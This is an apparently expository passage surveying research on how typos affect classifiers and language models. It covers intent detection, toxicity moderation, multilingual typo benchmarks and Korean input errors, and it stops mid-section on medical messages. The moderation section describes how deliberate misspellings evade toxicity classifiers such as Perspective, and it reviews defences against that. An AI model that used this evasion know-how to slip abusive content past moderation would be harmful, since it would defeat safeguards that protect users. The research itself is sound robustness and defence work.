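The model's confidence after the typo is more useful, since the software compares that number with the threshold. In one of the English examples, the model classified "open temperature" as a weather question with a probability of 0.9993. With the spelling "temprature", it classified the request as one to play music, but with a probability of only 0.33. In the two Portuguese examples, it gave the wrong intents probabilities of 0.92 and 0.90. A threshold of 0.95 would have sent all three misspelled requests to a person. But a threshold low enough to accept 999 of every 1,000 clean requests would probably have accepted at least the two Portuguese ones.

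A confidence threshold can also fail when an option's name contradicts its written definition. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that one version of Laya fell to 13.6% accuracy in this situation. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in only 24% of pairs, so wrong answers usually ranked higher.

### Clean training text

Brom and Weigang attribute the weakness to training text that is too clean. Misspellings should be rare in that text, because FitzGerald and colleagues had three workers check every translated request for spelling, among other things.

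However, Laya was already sensitive to typos before it was fine-tuned on clean text. The released version, which had no such training on MASSIVE, lost more accuracy to noise than the fine-tuned one, and a single chosen typo changed its decisions far more often. Fine-tuning on clean examples made the model more accurate and less sensitive to typos, but much of the original weakness remained. How well a model handles typos also depends on its pretraining text, which may contain many of them.

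Fine-tuning also taught the model how common each intent is. Given an empty request, the fine-tuned Laya picked the right option 42% of the time, compared with 18% before fine-tuning, largely because it tended to choose whichever of the five intents was most frequent in its training data. In noisy-channel terms, it had learned a strong prior, which may decide the answer when a typo ruins the one word that identifies the intent, although Brom and Weigang did not test that directly.

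A different task shows more clearly how the training text determines which changes to the input matter. Brom and Weigang fine-tuned Laya to tell fake Portuguese news texts from real ones, and it reached 98% accuracy. Typos lowered its accuracy by only half a point, perhaps because a news text has many words to go on. Removing the punctuation lowered it by 34 points, because the fake texts in the training data had more exclamation and quotation marks and the model relied on them. A version trained on text without punctuation or capitals scored 93% on such text, compared with 61% for the original, but it scored 7 points lower than the original on unaltered texts.

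### Training with noise

For the voice-assistant requests, the remedy had no such drawback. Brom and Weigang repeated the fine-tuning after adding a randomly chosen type of noise to half of the training requests. The noisy requests needed no new labels, because misspelling a request doesn't change its intent. They trained three times with noise and three times without, and compared the averages.

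| Gain from training with noise | Portuguese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text | +0.3 points (−0.1 to 0.8) | +0.3 points (−0.2 to 0.8) |
| Mixed noise, 10% of words | +1.6 points (0.7 to 2.4) | +0.8 points (0.1 to 1.5) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. On clean text, training with noise made no detectable difference, and the intervals rule out a loss large enough to matter. On noisy Portuguese, it raised accuracy from 93.0% to 94.6%. The ordinary model scored 96.4% on clean Portuguese, so training with noise recovered 1.6 of the 3.4 points lost to noise, or about half. The English gain is less certain because its interval starts at 0.1, barely above zero, and Brom and Weigang did not correct for the number of comparisons. They planned these analyses in advance but class them as exploratory.

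The test probably overstates the remedy's benefit, too, because the training and test noise came from the same set of simulated errors. Real users also abbreviate and mix languages, and training on this noise doesn't prepare a model for that.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports the same pattern for language models. Adding character errors during instruction training raised accuracy on noisy text and kept accuracy on clean text within a point of the original, for both news topics and sentiment. Adding the errors in a separate round of training afterwards worked much worse. One version destroyed the models' accuracy on the tasks, and a gentler one gained only 5 to 8 points on noisy sentiment examples.

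Even the improved Laya would not reach the promised 95% by itself, since it reaches only 94.6%. The operator also has to choose the threshold on requests that contain the errors users make. Brom and Weigang tried something close to this in a simulated stream of 9,000 Portuguese requests, in which the share of noisy ones rose and fell. When they chose a new threshold after every 500 requests, the accuracy of the automatic decisions fell below 95% in about 1% of these blocks. When they retrained the model on a fixed schedule instead, it fell below 95% in 44% of the blocks. However, choosing the new thresholds required people to label 334 of every 1,000 requests. Another option is to correct the spelling before classification, but this introduces errors too.

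### The missing human readers

Brom and Weigang did not test people on these requests. Readers would probably cope well with most of the random typos, since a single damaged word slows them down very little. But some of the typos replace letters, which is harder to undo than a swap, and a seven-word request gives readers less context to help them.

To compare human readers with the classifier, researchers would have to give Portuguese and English speakers the same damaged requests and the same five options. They would also have to include the clean requests, because people may not always agree with the official label. For example, the dataset labels "Open temperature" as a weather question, but it isn't obvious what the user wants, even with perfect spelling.

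## Toxicity and sentiment classifiers facing deliberate misspellings

People who write abuse or spam can misspell words deliberately to evade a classifier, and can keep trying new spellings until one gets through. The defender has to stop this adversarial noise without blocking the many people who misspell words by accident. Both misses (harmful messages that the classifier lets through) and false alarms (harmless messages that it flags) therefore matter.

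In early 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective, a free online service that gives a comment a toxicity score from 0% to 100%. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive others out of the discussion. That February, in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested nine phrases from the service's demonstration page. Small changes to the spelling of the abusive words lowered the phrases' scores from 79–91% to 2–20%. Swapping two inner letters of "stupid", for example, lowered the score of "It's stupid and wrong" from 89% to 17%. The researchers did not test readers, but a swap like this delays a reader by less than a tenth of a second.

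Perspective handled random misspellings somewhat better than deliberate ones. But a deliberate misspelling that evaded it in one phrase was likely to evade it in others, so an attacker could reuse that misspelling without searching for a new one.

The service also raised false alarms. When Hosseini and colleagues negated the same phrases ("It's not stupid and wrong"), the toxicity scores stayed between 65% and 84%. Both failures suggest that the model relied heavily on individual words, so it missed misspelled insults but still reacted to correctly spelled ones after "not". As remedies, the researchers considered checking the spelling first, which might cause more false alarms, and training on every variant of every word, which seemed impractical.

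### What became of Perspective

By 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) described a new model that reads text as bytes, partly because a model with a fixed vocabulary can fail on misspelled words. Half of its pretraining text came from a collection of about 4.6 billion messages and comments, which probably contained many of the spellings people use to get past moderators. Lees and colleagues reported better results on disguised text but described the work as unfinished.

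Perspective closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a separate tool. The closure rules out any repeat of the 2017 experiment, although a faithful repeat was already impossible because Jigsaw had retrained the model without publishing version numbers. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that when other researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, but nobody will be able to test new misspellings on it after it closes.

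### Correcting the words first

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested a more elaborate version of spell checking. They passed sentences from film reviews through a word recogniser, a small neural network that predicts the intended words, before a classifier labelled them as positive or negative.

The recogniser receives each word as its first letter, its last letter, and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order. "Wait" becomes "w", "t", and one each of "a" and "i", and "wiat" gives the same result. A missing or extra middle letter changes only one count. However, some real words also become identical, such as "form" and "from", and only context can separate them. The network therefore reads the whole sentence in both directions before choosing a word for each position. The researchers trained it on film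 reviews with deliberately misspelled words, using the original words as the correct answers. In noisy-channel terms, it learned which words are likely from the reviews and which errors are likely from the misspellings.

The network has a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, and about 5% of the words in the test reviews did not occur in its training text. Pruthi and colleagues compared three ways of handling a word the network cannot identify: leaving it as typed, passing it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, and replacing it with the neutral word "a".

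The classifier was BERT, a bidirectional encoder from Google. For each sentence, the attack tried typos in the inner letters of words with at least four letters until the label changed.

| Defence | Accuracy before attack | One typo | Two typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Further training on typos that fooled the classifier | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
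| Recogniser, unknown words left as typed | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words passed to a second one | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words replaced by "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

A single chosen typo lowered BERT's accuracy below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The best defence recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean text by 2 points. Further training on successful attacks hardly helped, because what the classifier learned about some misspelled words did not carry over to others. Human readers could still recognise the original opinion in 48 of 50 reviews that the classifier had got wrong after an attack, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

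Oddly, the best defence was not the most accurate recogniser. With "a" for unknown words, it got 10.6% of words wrong, compared with 6.9% when a second recogniser helped. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by what they call sensitivity, which they average over many sentences:

$$S = \frac{\text{number of different inputs that reach the classifier}}{\text{number of misspellings tried}}$$

If the recogniser leaves unknown words as typed, 100 misspellings of a word give the classifier about 30 different inputs. If it replaces unknown words with "a", the number falls to about 11. A wrong correction often leaves the label unchanged, but the attacker needs only one input that changes it, so having fewer inputs to try makes the attack harder.

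Replacing unknown words with "a" also destroys information. On a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same, it lowered accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84% because it changed correctly spelled names. In moderation, the unknown word might be a new insult, which the classifier would then miss. The test also favoured the recogniser, since the attack never changed the first and last letters, on which the recogniser relies most. However, a real attacker may get fewer attempts. Hosseini and colleagues suggested temporarily blocking users whose comments repeatedly fail the filter, which would make it harder to search for a misspelling that gets through.

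### Giving similar words the same code

Testing a classifier on some typos cannot guarantee that no other typo will fool it. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) sought such a guarantee against an attacker who may put one typo in the inner letters of every word. This attacker can turn "the movie was miserable" into more than 431 million variants, too many to test one by one. Even a limited search reduced BERT's average accuracy on six language tasks from 86.2% to 6.6%. When Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser processed the text first, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 35.3%.

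Jones and colleagues replace each word with a code that most typos cannot change, rather than guessing the intended word. In the strictest version, two words share a code whenever a single typo in each can produce the same string. A misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. The classifier receives only the codes, so it cannot distinguish words that share a code from each other or from their misspellings. Most sentences have only a few possible coded versions, so they can run the classifier on all of them and count a sentence as safe only if every version gets the right label.

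The drawback is that different words get the same code. Adding an "h" turns "treat" into "threat", so the two must share one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a moderator receives 1,000 messages, of which 800 read "That was a treat" and are harmless, and 200 read "That was a threat" and are harmful. Typos affect only the last word.

| Codes | Right on clean text | Right after the worst typo in each message |
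|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1,000 | 0 |
| Shared, everything labelled harmless | 800 (200 misses) | 800 |
| Shared, everything labelled harmful | 200 (800 false alarms) | 200 |

If the two words have separate codes, the classifier labels every message correctly until a typo turns one word into the other. Giving both words the same code stops typos from affecting the result, but the classifier then has to give all the messages the same label, so it gets some wrong even when every word is spelled correctly.

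The worst-case column assumes that the writers of harmless messages also make the most damaging typo. If only the writers of threats choose their typos, separate codes still get 800 messages right, at least as many as the shared code. A guarantee that covers every message can therefore overstate the benefit for moderation, where most people have no reason to attack the classifier.

Merging also spreads along chains. "Treat" and "trust" can both become "trest", so "trust" gets the same code too, although no single typo in each could make "threat" and "trust" look the same. To limit this, Jones and colleagues form the groups by maximising a weighted sum:

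$$\Phi = \gamma\,\text{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}$$

Fidelity is higher when frequent words keep separate codes, and stability is higher when typos rarely change a word's code. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives the strict version, and setting it to 1 gives every word its own code. At the chosen value of 0.3, average accuracy was 76.1% on clean text and 71.3% against every typo the attacker could make. Ordinary BERT scored about 10 points higher on clean text but far lower under attack.

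The losses are greatest for the rarer words in a group, because a classifier learns to treat a code much like its most frequent member. If an abusive word shares a code with an everyday one, it will often be the rarer of the two, and the classifier will tend to miss it. Human readers avoid much of this problem by using the rest of the sentence, which does not affect the codes because each word is coded separately.

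### Training on disguised text

Training on misspelled examples did little for Pruthi and colleagues, but it has worked well for Korean. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) started from 2,294 pairs of sentences, one toxic and one neutral. They derived obfuscation rules from disguised text that Korean speakers had posted online, and applied them to both sentences in each pair. Because the neutral sentences are disguised too, a classifier cannot score well by treating disguise as a sign of abuse.

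The table gives F1 scores for XLM-R, a multilingual classifier already trained to detect toxic text. Misses and false alarms both lower the score.

| Further training | Plain test sentences | Disguised test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 56.8 |
| Plain text | 95.1 | 53.7 |
| Disguised text | 96.3 | 89.6 |
| Both | 96.2 | 88.1 |

Training on plain text made the classifier much better at plain text and slightly worse at disguised text. Training with disguised examples greatly improved its performance on disguised text without reducing its performance on plain text. HateBERT, which had earlier been trained on English text, gained less. Its F1 score on disguised sentences was 65.9 after training on plain text and 71.7 after training with disguised examples. Because F1 combines false positives and false negatives, readers cannot tell from these scores how many harmless disguised sentences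 the classifiers flagged.

The training and test sentences were disguised by the same rules, so the gain is probably larger than it would be in practice. Lee and colleagues checked this on the related task of restoring the original wording, using 144 disguised reviews from travel and map sites. Training on their dataset raised the language model Qwen2.5's score on these reviews from 11.4 to 22.0 out of 100 for character overlap. The trained model scored 36.3 on their own test sentences. Three native speakers averaged 82.1 on 500 of those sentences, so people could still recover most of the text.

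Training on altered comments can also make a classifier less accurate on unaltered ones. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports that a BERT toxicity classifier got every adversarially altered comment wrong before such training and 65.8% of them right afterwards, but its accuracy on unaltered comments fell from 94.9% to 88.7%. Switching off two of the model's attention heads, components that pass information between words, worked equally well against the attacks and lowered accuracy on unaltered comments by only 0.2 points. On a second dataset, however, training worked best.

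### Language models as moderators

Large language models are trained on far more text than these classifiers, and they can follow an instruction to watch for disguised words. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve such models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on Chinese messages. They altered the shapes of some characters and compared each model's decisions on the original and altered messages.

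Across 176,916 comparisons, the miss rate rose by 6.1 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 4.7. Of the decisions the models had got right, 24.3% became wrong, but accuracy fell by only 5 points because some wrong decisions also became right.

The models missed more harmful messages when characters were altered in the words that made a message harmful than when they were altered in the surrounding words, and altering both raised the miss rate by 12.5 points. False alarms rose by about 5 points whichever part was altered. The models may therefore have flagged messages because the writing was unusual, although the experiment does not establish this. Wang and colleagues warn against flagging writing just because it is unusual, since dialect, mixed scripts and playful typography are not harmful.

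Telling the models to expect disguised characters hardly helped. With text input, it raised the share of correct decisions that stayed correct after the characters were altered from 83.6% to 84.6% for one type of alteration and from 76.2% to 77.6% for the other. Better reading would not be enough either, because in 27% to 39% of answers, depending on how strictly the researchers compared the wording, a model recovered the message but chose the wrong label.

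People also found the messages harder to label than to read. Two annotators identified the original character in 99% of cases, even without context. But when annotators labelled the messages independently, before settling their differences, their agreement was only 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' "wrong" labels therefore include some messages that people disagreed about.

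### How much misspellings matter in practice

Misspellings seem to explain few of the hateful messages that classifiers miss among ordinary comments. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 and recorded the likely reasons for a sample of each service's misses. Spelling variations accounted for 0% to 3% of the sampled messages, while hatred expressed without openly abusive words accounted for 19% to 28%. But the test messages came from existing research datasets, and nobody had chosen their spellings to defeat these particular services, so the result is weak evidence of how the services would handle a determined attacker.

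The audit also shows how differently the services balance misses against false alarms. These figures are for 50,000 comments, half of them toxic.

| Service | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Google's service missed almost no harmful comments, but only because it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. Many of the services' false alarms were sentences that mention a group, such as gay or Jewish people, or that argue against hatred.

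On most websites, far fewer than half of the comments are toxic, which makes false alarms more important. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 comments are toxic. At Perspective's rates, the classifier would catch 158 of them and miss 42, but it would also flag 323 harmless comments, so about two out of three flags would be wrong. This is one reason to have a person review flagged comments, and Jigsaw advised against full automation. False alarms also limit how readily a defence can treat odd spellings as signs of toxicity. A change that lowered the miss rate by 10 percentage points and raised the false-alarm rate by 1 point would catch 20 more toxic comments and flag 98 more harmless ones.

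## Typing errors in twelve languages

Most people who misspell a word have hit the wrong key by accident and want the program to understand them anyway. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a typo generator, MulTypo, that imitates such slips in twelve languages, and used it to test 18 language models in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*.

### How MulTypo makes a typo

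The user sets a typo rate, and MulTypo multiplies it by the number of words to get the number of typos. A 20-word question at a 10% rate gets two typos. The program makes each typo in four steps.

1. It picks a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, because longer words attract more typos. A nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to be hit as a four-letter one. Each hit halves the word's weight, which spreads the typos out.
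2. It picks a letter, but never the first, because typists rarely get that one wrong. The weights rise evenly from 0.1 for the second letter to 0.2 for the last. In "problem", the last letter has a 22% chance and the second an 11% chance.
3. It picks an error. An extra letter has a probability of 15.25%, and a replaced letter, a missing letter and a swap have 28.25% each.
4. It applies the keyboard layout of the language. A replacement or extra letter must come from the next key to the left or right, so "o" can become only "i" or "p". Two letters can swap only if different hands type them. "Wait" can become "wiat", because the left hand types "a" and the right hand types "i", but no two letters in "were" can swap, because the left hand types them all.

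MulTypo doesn't add typos to numbers, whether written as digits or words, because changing a number would change the question. The rule protects every word that contains a number word, so it also excludes "money" and "weight", which contain "one" and "eight". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the noise milder than in real typing.

At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. MulTypo made the typos in half of the sentences, and a random generator made the same four kinds of error in the other half without regard to the keyboard. In English, people judged 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural on average, compared with 4.8 of the random generator's. MulTypo did significantly better in eleven of the twelve languages, but not in Arabic (6.0 against 6.6). The test included no sentences with real typos, so it is unclear whether 10 out of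 15 is a good score. Some judges also knew the language poorly, including nine of the 15 for Georgian, who had only basic knowledge.

### Why arithmetic suffers

The 18 models come from three families: Gemma 3 (Google, 2025), Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) and OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI, 2024–2025). All are small, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. There are three sizes from each family, and each size comes in a base version, which was only pretrained, and an instruction-tuned version, which was also trained to follow instructions. The five tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, exam questions, arithmetic word problems and translation. Typos affected 10%, 40% or 70% of the words, but never the instructions.

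Typos affected sentence judgement least, and the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models scored almost the same on it with 10% typos as without. Their average accuracy on arithmetic fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at the highest typo rate.

Solving an arithmetic word problem requires details that the gist leaves out. In one problem, Poppy places a quarter of a 1,000-piece puzzle, and her mother then places a third of the remaining pieces, which leaves 500. A solver who misses the word "remaining" takes a third of 1,000 instead and gets 417, even though every number is intact. When typos were added, one OLMo 2 model got this problem wrong in English, German and Russian.

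Errors also accumulate over several steps. Suppose typos lower the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97% (invented numbers). Accuracy on a one-step judgement then falls by 2 points, while accuracy on a four-step calculation falls from $0.99^4 \approx 96\%$ to $0.97^4 \approx 89\%$. The test's 200-token limit on arithmetic answers may have made the drop larger, since a model that first restates a garbled question has fewer tokens left to solve it.

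But part of the difference between the tasks comes from guessing, which scores about 33% on sentence judgement, with its three possible answers, and almost nothing on arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues give exact scores in four languages for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. As the typo rate rose from 10% to 70%, the model's score fell from 55.8% to 43.2% on sentence judgement and from 53.8% to 38.8% on arithmetic. Measured by its margin over guessing, the model held up better on arithmetic, where it lost 28% of that margin, than on sentence judgement, where it lost 56%.

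### Model size and instruction tuning

The next table gives the instruction-tuned models' average scores at a 10% typo rate, with the relative drop from clean text in brackets.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 21.5 (9.9%) | 48.5 (5.7%) | 59.1 (3.7%) |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 16.3 (9.5%) | 29.2 (7.9%) | 36.8 (4.3%) |
| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 27.9 (5.7%) | 44.5 (8.2%) | 47.2 (5.7%) |

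Larger models lost a smaller share of their accuracy to typos in the Gemma and OLMo families, but not in Qwen3. High accuracy on clean text doesn't guarantee robustness to typos either. Ganesh and colleagues found that Qwen2-7B (2024) was the most accurate model on clean MASSIVE requests, but it lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B (2024).

Instruction tuning raised scores without making the models less sensitive to typos. At a typo rate of 40%, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% on arithmetic, and tuned models often lost at least as many points as base models. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a model that starts higher has more points to lose. Adding more worked examples to the prompt, up to five, didn't reduce the losses either.

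### Differences between languages

Zhao and colleagues had results on at least three tasks for eight of the twelve languages. The table shows the relative loss in score at a typo rate of 10%. A negative number means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 | Tasks missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | none |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% | none |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% | none |
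| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% | none |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% | none |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% | arithmetic, exam questions |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% | exam questions |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% | sentence judgement |

The missing tasks distort the comparison. Greek's average loss is lower partly because it leaves out arithmetic, and Bengali's is higher partly because it leaves out sentence judgement. Among the five languages with all the tasks, the average loss across the three model families is 2.2% for English, about 4% for German and French, 7.4% for Arabic and 9.3% for Hindi. That order fits Zhao and colleagues' proposed explanation that models cope better in languages with plenty of training text and a Latin script. However, the model families differ greatly, and Qwen3 lost more in English than in German, French or Russian.

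Translation follows the same pattern. The typos were in the source text, so the models coped with them better when translating from English than into it. Translation and reading comprehension were the only tasks in Armenian, Georgian, Hebrew and Tamil.

### Realistic typos, random typos and pretraining text

The models generally handled MulTypo's typos better than random ones. Zhao and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 4B on typos from Wikipedia's edit history. These are the model's arithmetic scores, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi.

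| Source of the typos | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.9% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| Wikipedia edits | 53.3% | 36.2% | 16.4% |
| MulTypo | 53.8% | 42.7% | 38.8% |

A second model, Qwen3-4B, also did significantly better with MulTypo's typos than with random ones on arithmetic and reading comprehension, but not on sentence judgement. Zhao and colleagues suggest that realistic typos are easier because similar ones occur in pretraining text.

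The Wikipedia results don't fit that explanation well. People's real errors should be the most familiar, yet models scored highest with MulTypo's typos in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and typo rate. One reason may be that some edits in the Wikipedia collection replaced a word with a different one instead of just misspelling it. MulTypo also leaves numbers and first letters unchanged, while Zhao and colleagues say only that the random generator ignores the keyboard. If the random generator also alters numbers, that alone could explain much of its effect on arithmetic.

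A direct test would count how often each misspelling occurs in a model's pretraining text, which is possible for OLMo because its developer publishes the training data. Researchers could then compare misspellings of the same word with the same kind of error and number of tokens but different frequencies. If exposure matters, models should do better with the more common misspellings. A stronger test would train two small models on the same text, with the misspellings corrected for one of them. The advantage of realistic typos should then shrink in the model trained on the corrected text.

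In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) sorted the inner letters of every longer word in Wikipedia into alphabetical order, so that "embedding" became "ebddeimng", and trained a small version of BERT (2018) on the result. It averaged 67.5 out of 100 on eight language tasks, compared with 71.2 for the same model trained on normal text, and reached 70.9 with four times as much training. So a model can learn to read badly distorted words if its pretraining text is full of them. But each word always had the same scrambled form, so the model was in effect learning a new vocabulary, whereas real typos vary. When Sperduti and Moreo sorted all the letters, including the first and last, the score stayed at about 69 however long they trained the model. The first and last letters therefore seem to carry information that the model can't recover from elsewhere.

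Few English words become identical when scrambled, as "form" and "from" do. Of about 1.1 million distinct word forms in the British National Corpus, only 1,372 match another when their letters are sorted. When the rest of the sentence was intact, ordinary BERT chose the right word 96.6% of the time. It did worse on a few similar pairs, choosing "spectre" over "sceptre" in only 39% of the sentences where "spectre" was right.

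Larger models can read scrambled text without special training. Sperduti and Moreo cite a 2023 study by Cao and others in which GPT-4 (2023) restored even heavily scrambled text almost perfectly. In a 2025 study by Wang and others, language models relied more on the form of the scrambled word than on its context. Human readers also rely a great deal on the letters.

### Errors inside a Korean syllable

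MulTypo assumes that each key press produces one visible letter. Japanese writers usually type sounds and convert them into characters, so they can make conversion errors, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) covers. Korean doesn't fit this assumption either, because its letters, the jamo, combine into square syllable blocks, each with an initial consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant. Leaving out the last letter of 감 ("gam") gives 가 ("ga"), which is also a proper syllable. Typing the letters in the wrong order breaks the block into loose letters (ㄱㅁㅏ), which rarely occur in edited text.

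In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) added five kinds of typing error to 35,030 multiple-choice exam questions but left the answer options unchanged. Each kind of error affected 5% to 25% of the syllables or spaces. The table gives the average accuracy of two of the models they tested, EXAONE 3.5 7.8B (2024) and Qwen3-4B (2025), and how often each kind of error occurs in a large collection of real Korean keyboard errors. Some real errors count as more than one kind.

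| Error | EXAONE | Qwen3 | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 50.5% | |
| Missing space | 46.9% | 50.4% | 43.5% |
| Neighbouring key | 43.7% | 46.8% | 39.5% |
| Missing final consonant | 43.3% | 46.3% | 19.6% |
| Repeated letter | 45.3% | 49.2% | 12.9% |
| Swapped letters | 41.4% | 46.4% | 3.9% |

A missing space, the most common error, did almost no harm, although Lee and Lee note that it disrupts human reading. Of the five kinds of error, swapped letters did the most harm to EXAONE, but they are rare in practice. An average over all five would therefore overstate the damage from everyday typing.

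Warning the models about typos hardly helped, and a Korean grammar corrector often lowered accuracy, partly because it left valid-looking syllables unchanged. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy for all four models in the study, but on clean questions too. In three of the four, it did not reduce the accuracy lost to swapped letters. For Qwen3-4B, reasoning added 3.2 points on clean text and only 1.1 points on text with swapped letters, so the gap between them widened. Lee and Lee could also detect typos from the models' internal vectors, where other researchers have looked for the repair of misspelled words.

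### Leading models

Larger commercial models can lose very little accuracy when a prompt contains typing errors. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, used MulTypo to add errors to English arithmetic problems and tested two leading models and two small ones on them.

| Model | Clean | 10% typos | 40% typos | 70% typos |
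|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 96.8% | 95.5% | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 95.5% | 94.1% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 87.2% | 85.1% | 79.0% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 76.9% | 74.2% | 69.2% | 58.1% |

At a typo rate of 10%, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 1.3 points. It fell far more when a program rewrote the problems to imitate second-language English, for example by dropping articles and changing the word order. Accuracy fell to 87.4% with rules based on French speakers' English and to 71.7% with rules based on Arabic speakers' English. Adding 10% typos to the version based on Arabic speakers' English lowered accuracy by only another half a point.

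However, the rewriting often changed a question's meaning or lost key information. Liu and colleagues had people compare 45 prompts from six tests with their altered versions. Depending on the first language imitated, only 60% to 73% of the rewritten prompts kept both the meaning and the key information. For typos, the figure was 88% at the 10% rate and 63% at the 70% rate. Accuracy therefore fell partly because some questions could no longer be answered as intended, and the rewritten text is a poor guide to how models treat real learners of English.

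GPT-5.2 was also less steady on other work. Its success rate at following explicit instructions about the form of an answer fell from 78.4% to 52.9% at a 70% typo rate, perhaps because typos changed the words that the answer had to contain. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report in *Brittlebench* that Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) lost about 2% on a broad exam from typos alone. They also tried splitting words, merging them and adding spaces. Over six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful of these changes lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 (2025) with minimal reasoning. The six open models lost between 7.1 and 9.4 points, so the leading models had no clear advantage.

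*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses. When 10% of the words contained a neighbouring-key typing error, the average accuracy of GPT-5.4 (2026) on four reasoning tests fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. The drop was larger, from 90.5% to 75.8%, when the model reasoned at length before answering.

Damaged numbers probably explain much of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues found that damaged numbers caused most of the failures on arithmetic, because the rest of the problem doesn't reveal what the number was. A person would fail such a problem too. Results from small models show how large the effect could be. Swapping letters in 10% of the words lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B (2024) on the arithmetic test by 28 points, while MulTypo's typos, which leave numbers unchanged, lowered the accuracy of the similar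 Llama 3 8B by under 3 points on the same test at the same rate. But in a follow-up experiment by Zhu and colleagues with 500 of the arithmetic problems, the same kind of swap at the same rate lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by only 1.2 points. Until someone explains that difference, Zhu and colleagues' results are weak evidence about how much accuracy leading models lose to ordinary typos.

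## Patient messages with typing errors, judged by models and clinicians

It is easy to tell when a typo has made a model get an arithmetic problem wrong, because the problem has one right answer. Medical advice is harder to judge because doctors often disagree about it. The direction of a mistake also matters, since an unnecessary appointment wastes time and money, while wrongly telling a patient to stay at home can leave a serious illness untreated.

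In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in ways meant to preserve the medical facts, and compared the advice four language models gave before and after the changes. The models were GPT-4 (2023), Llama 3 (2024) with 70 and with 8 billion parameters, and Palmyra-Med (2023), a smaller model for medical use. The messages came from 61 invented cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions posted on Reddit. The researchers left out conditions specific to one gender, so that gender should not affect the advice.

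They made nine changes. Five used simple text rules to add typos, add extra spaces, put everything in capitals, put everything in lower case, or turn full stops into exclamation marks. For the other four, Llama 3 8B rewrote the message to swap the patient's gender, remove all signs of it, add uncertain wording ("I think", "perhaps") or add dramatic wording ("Oh god", "really").

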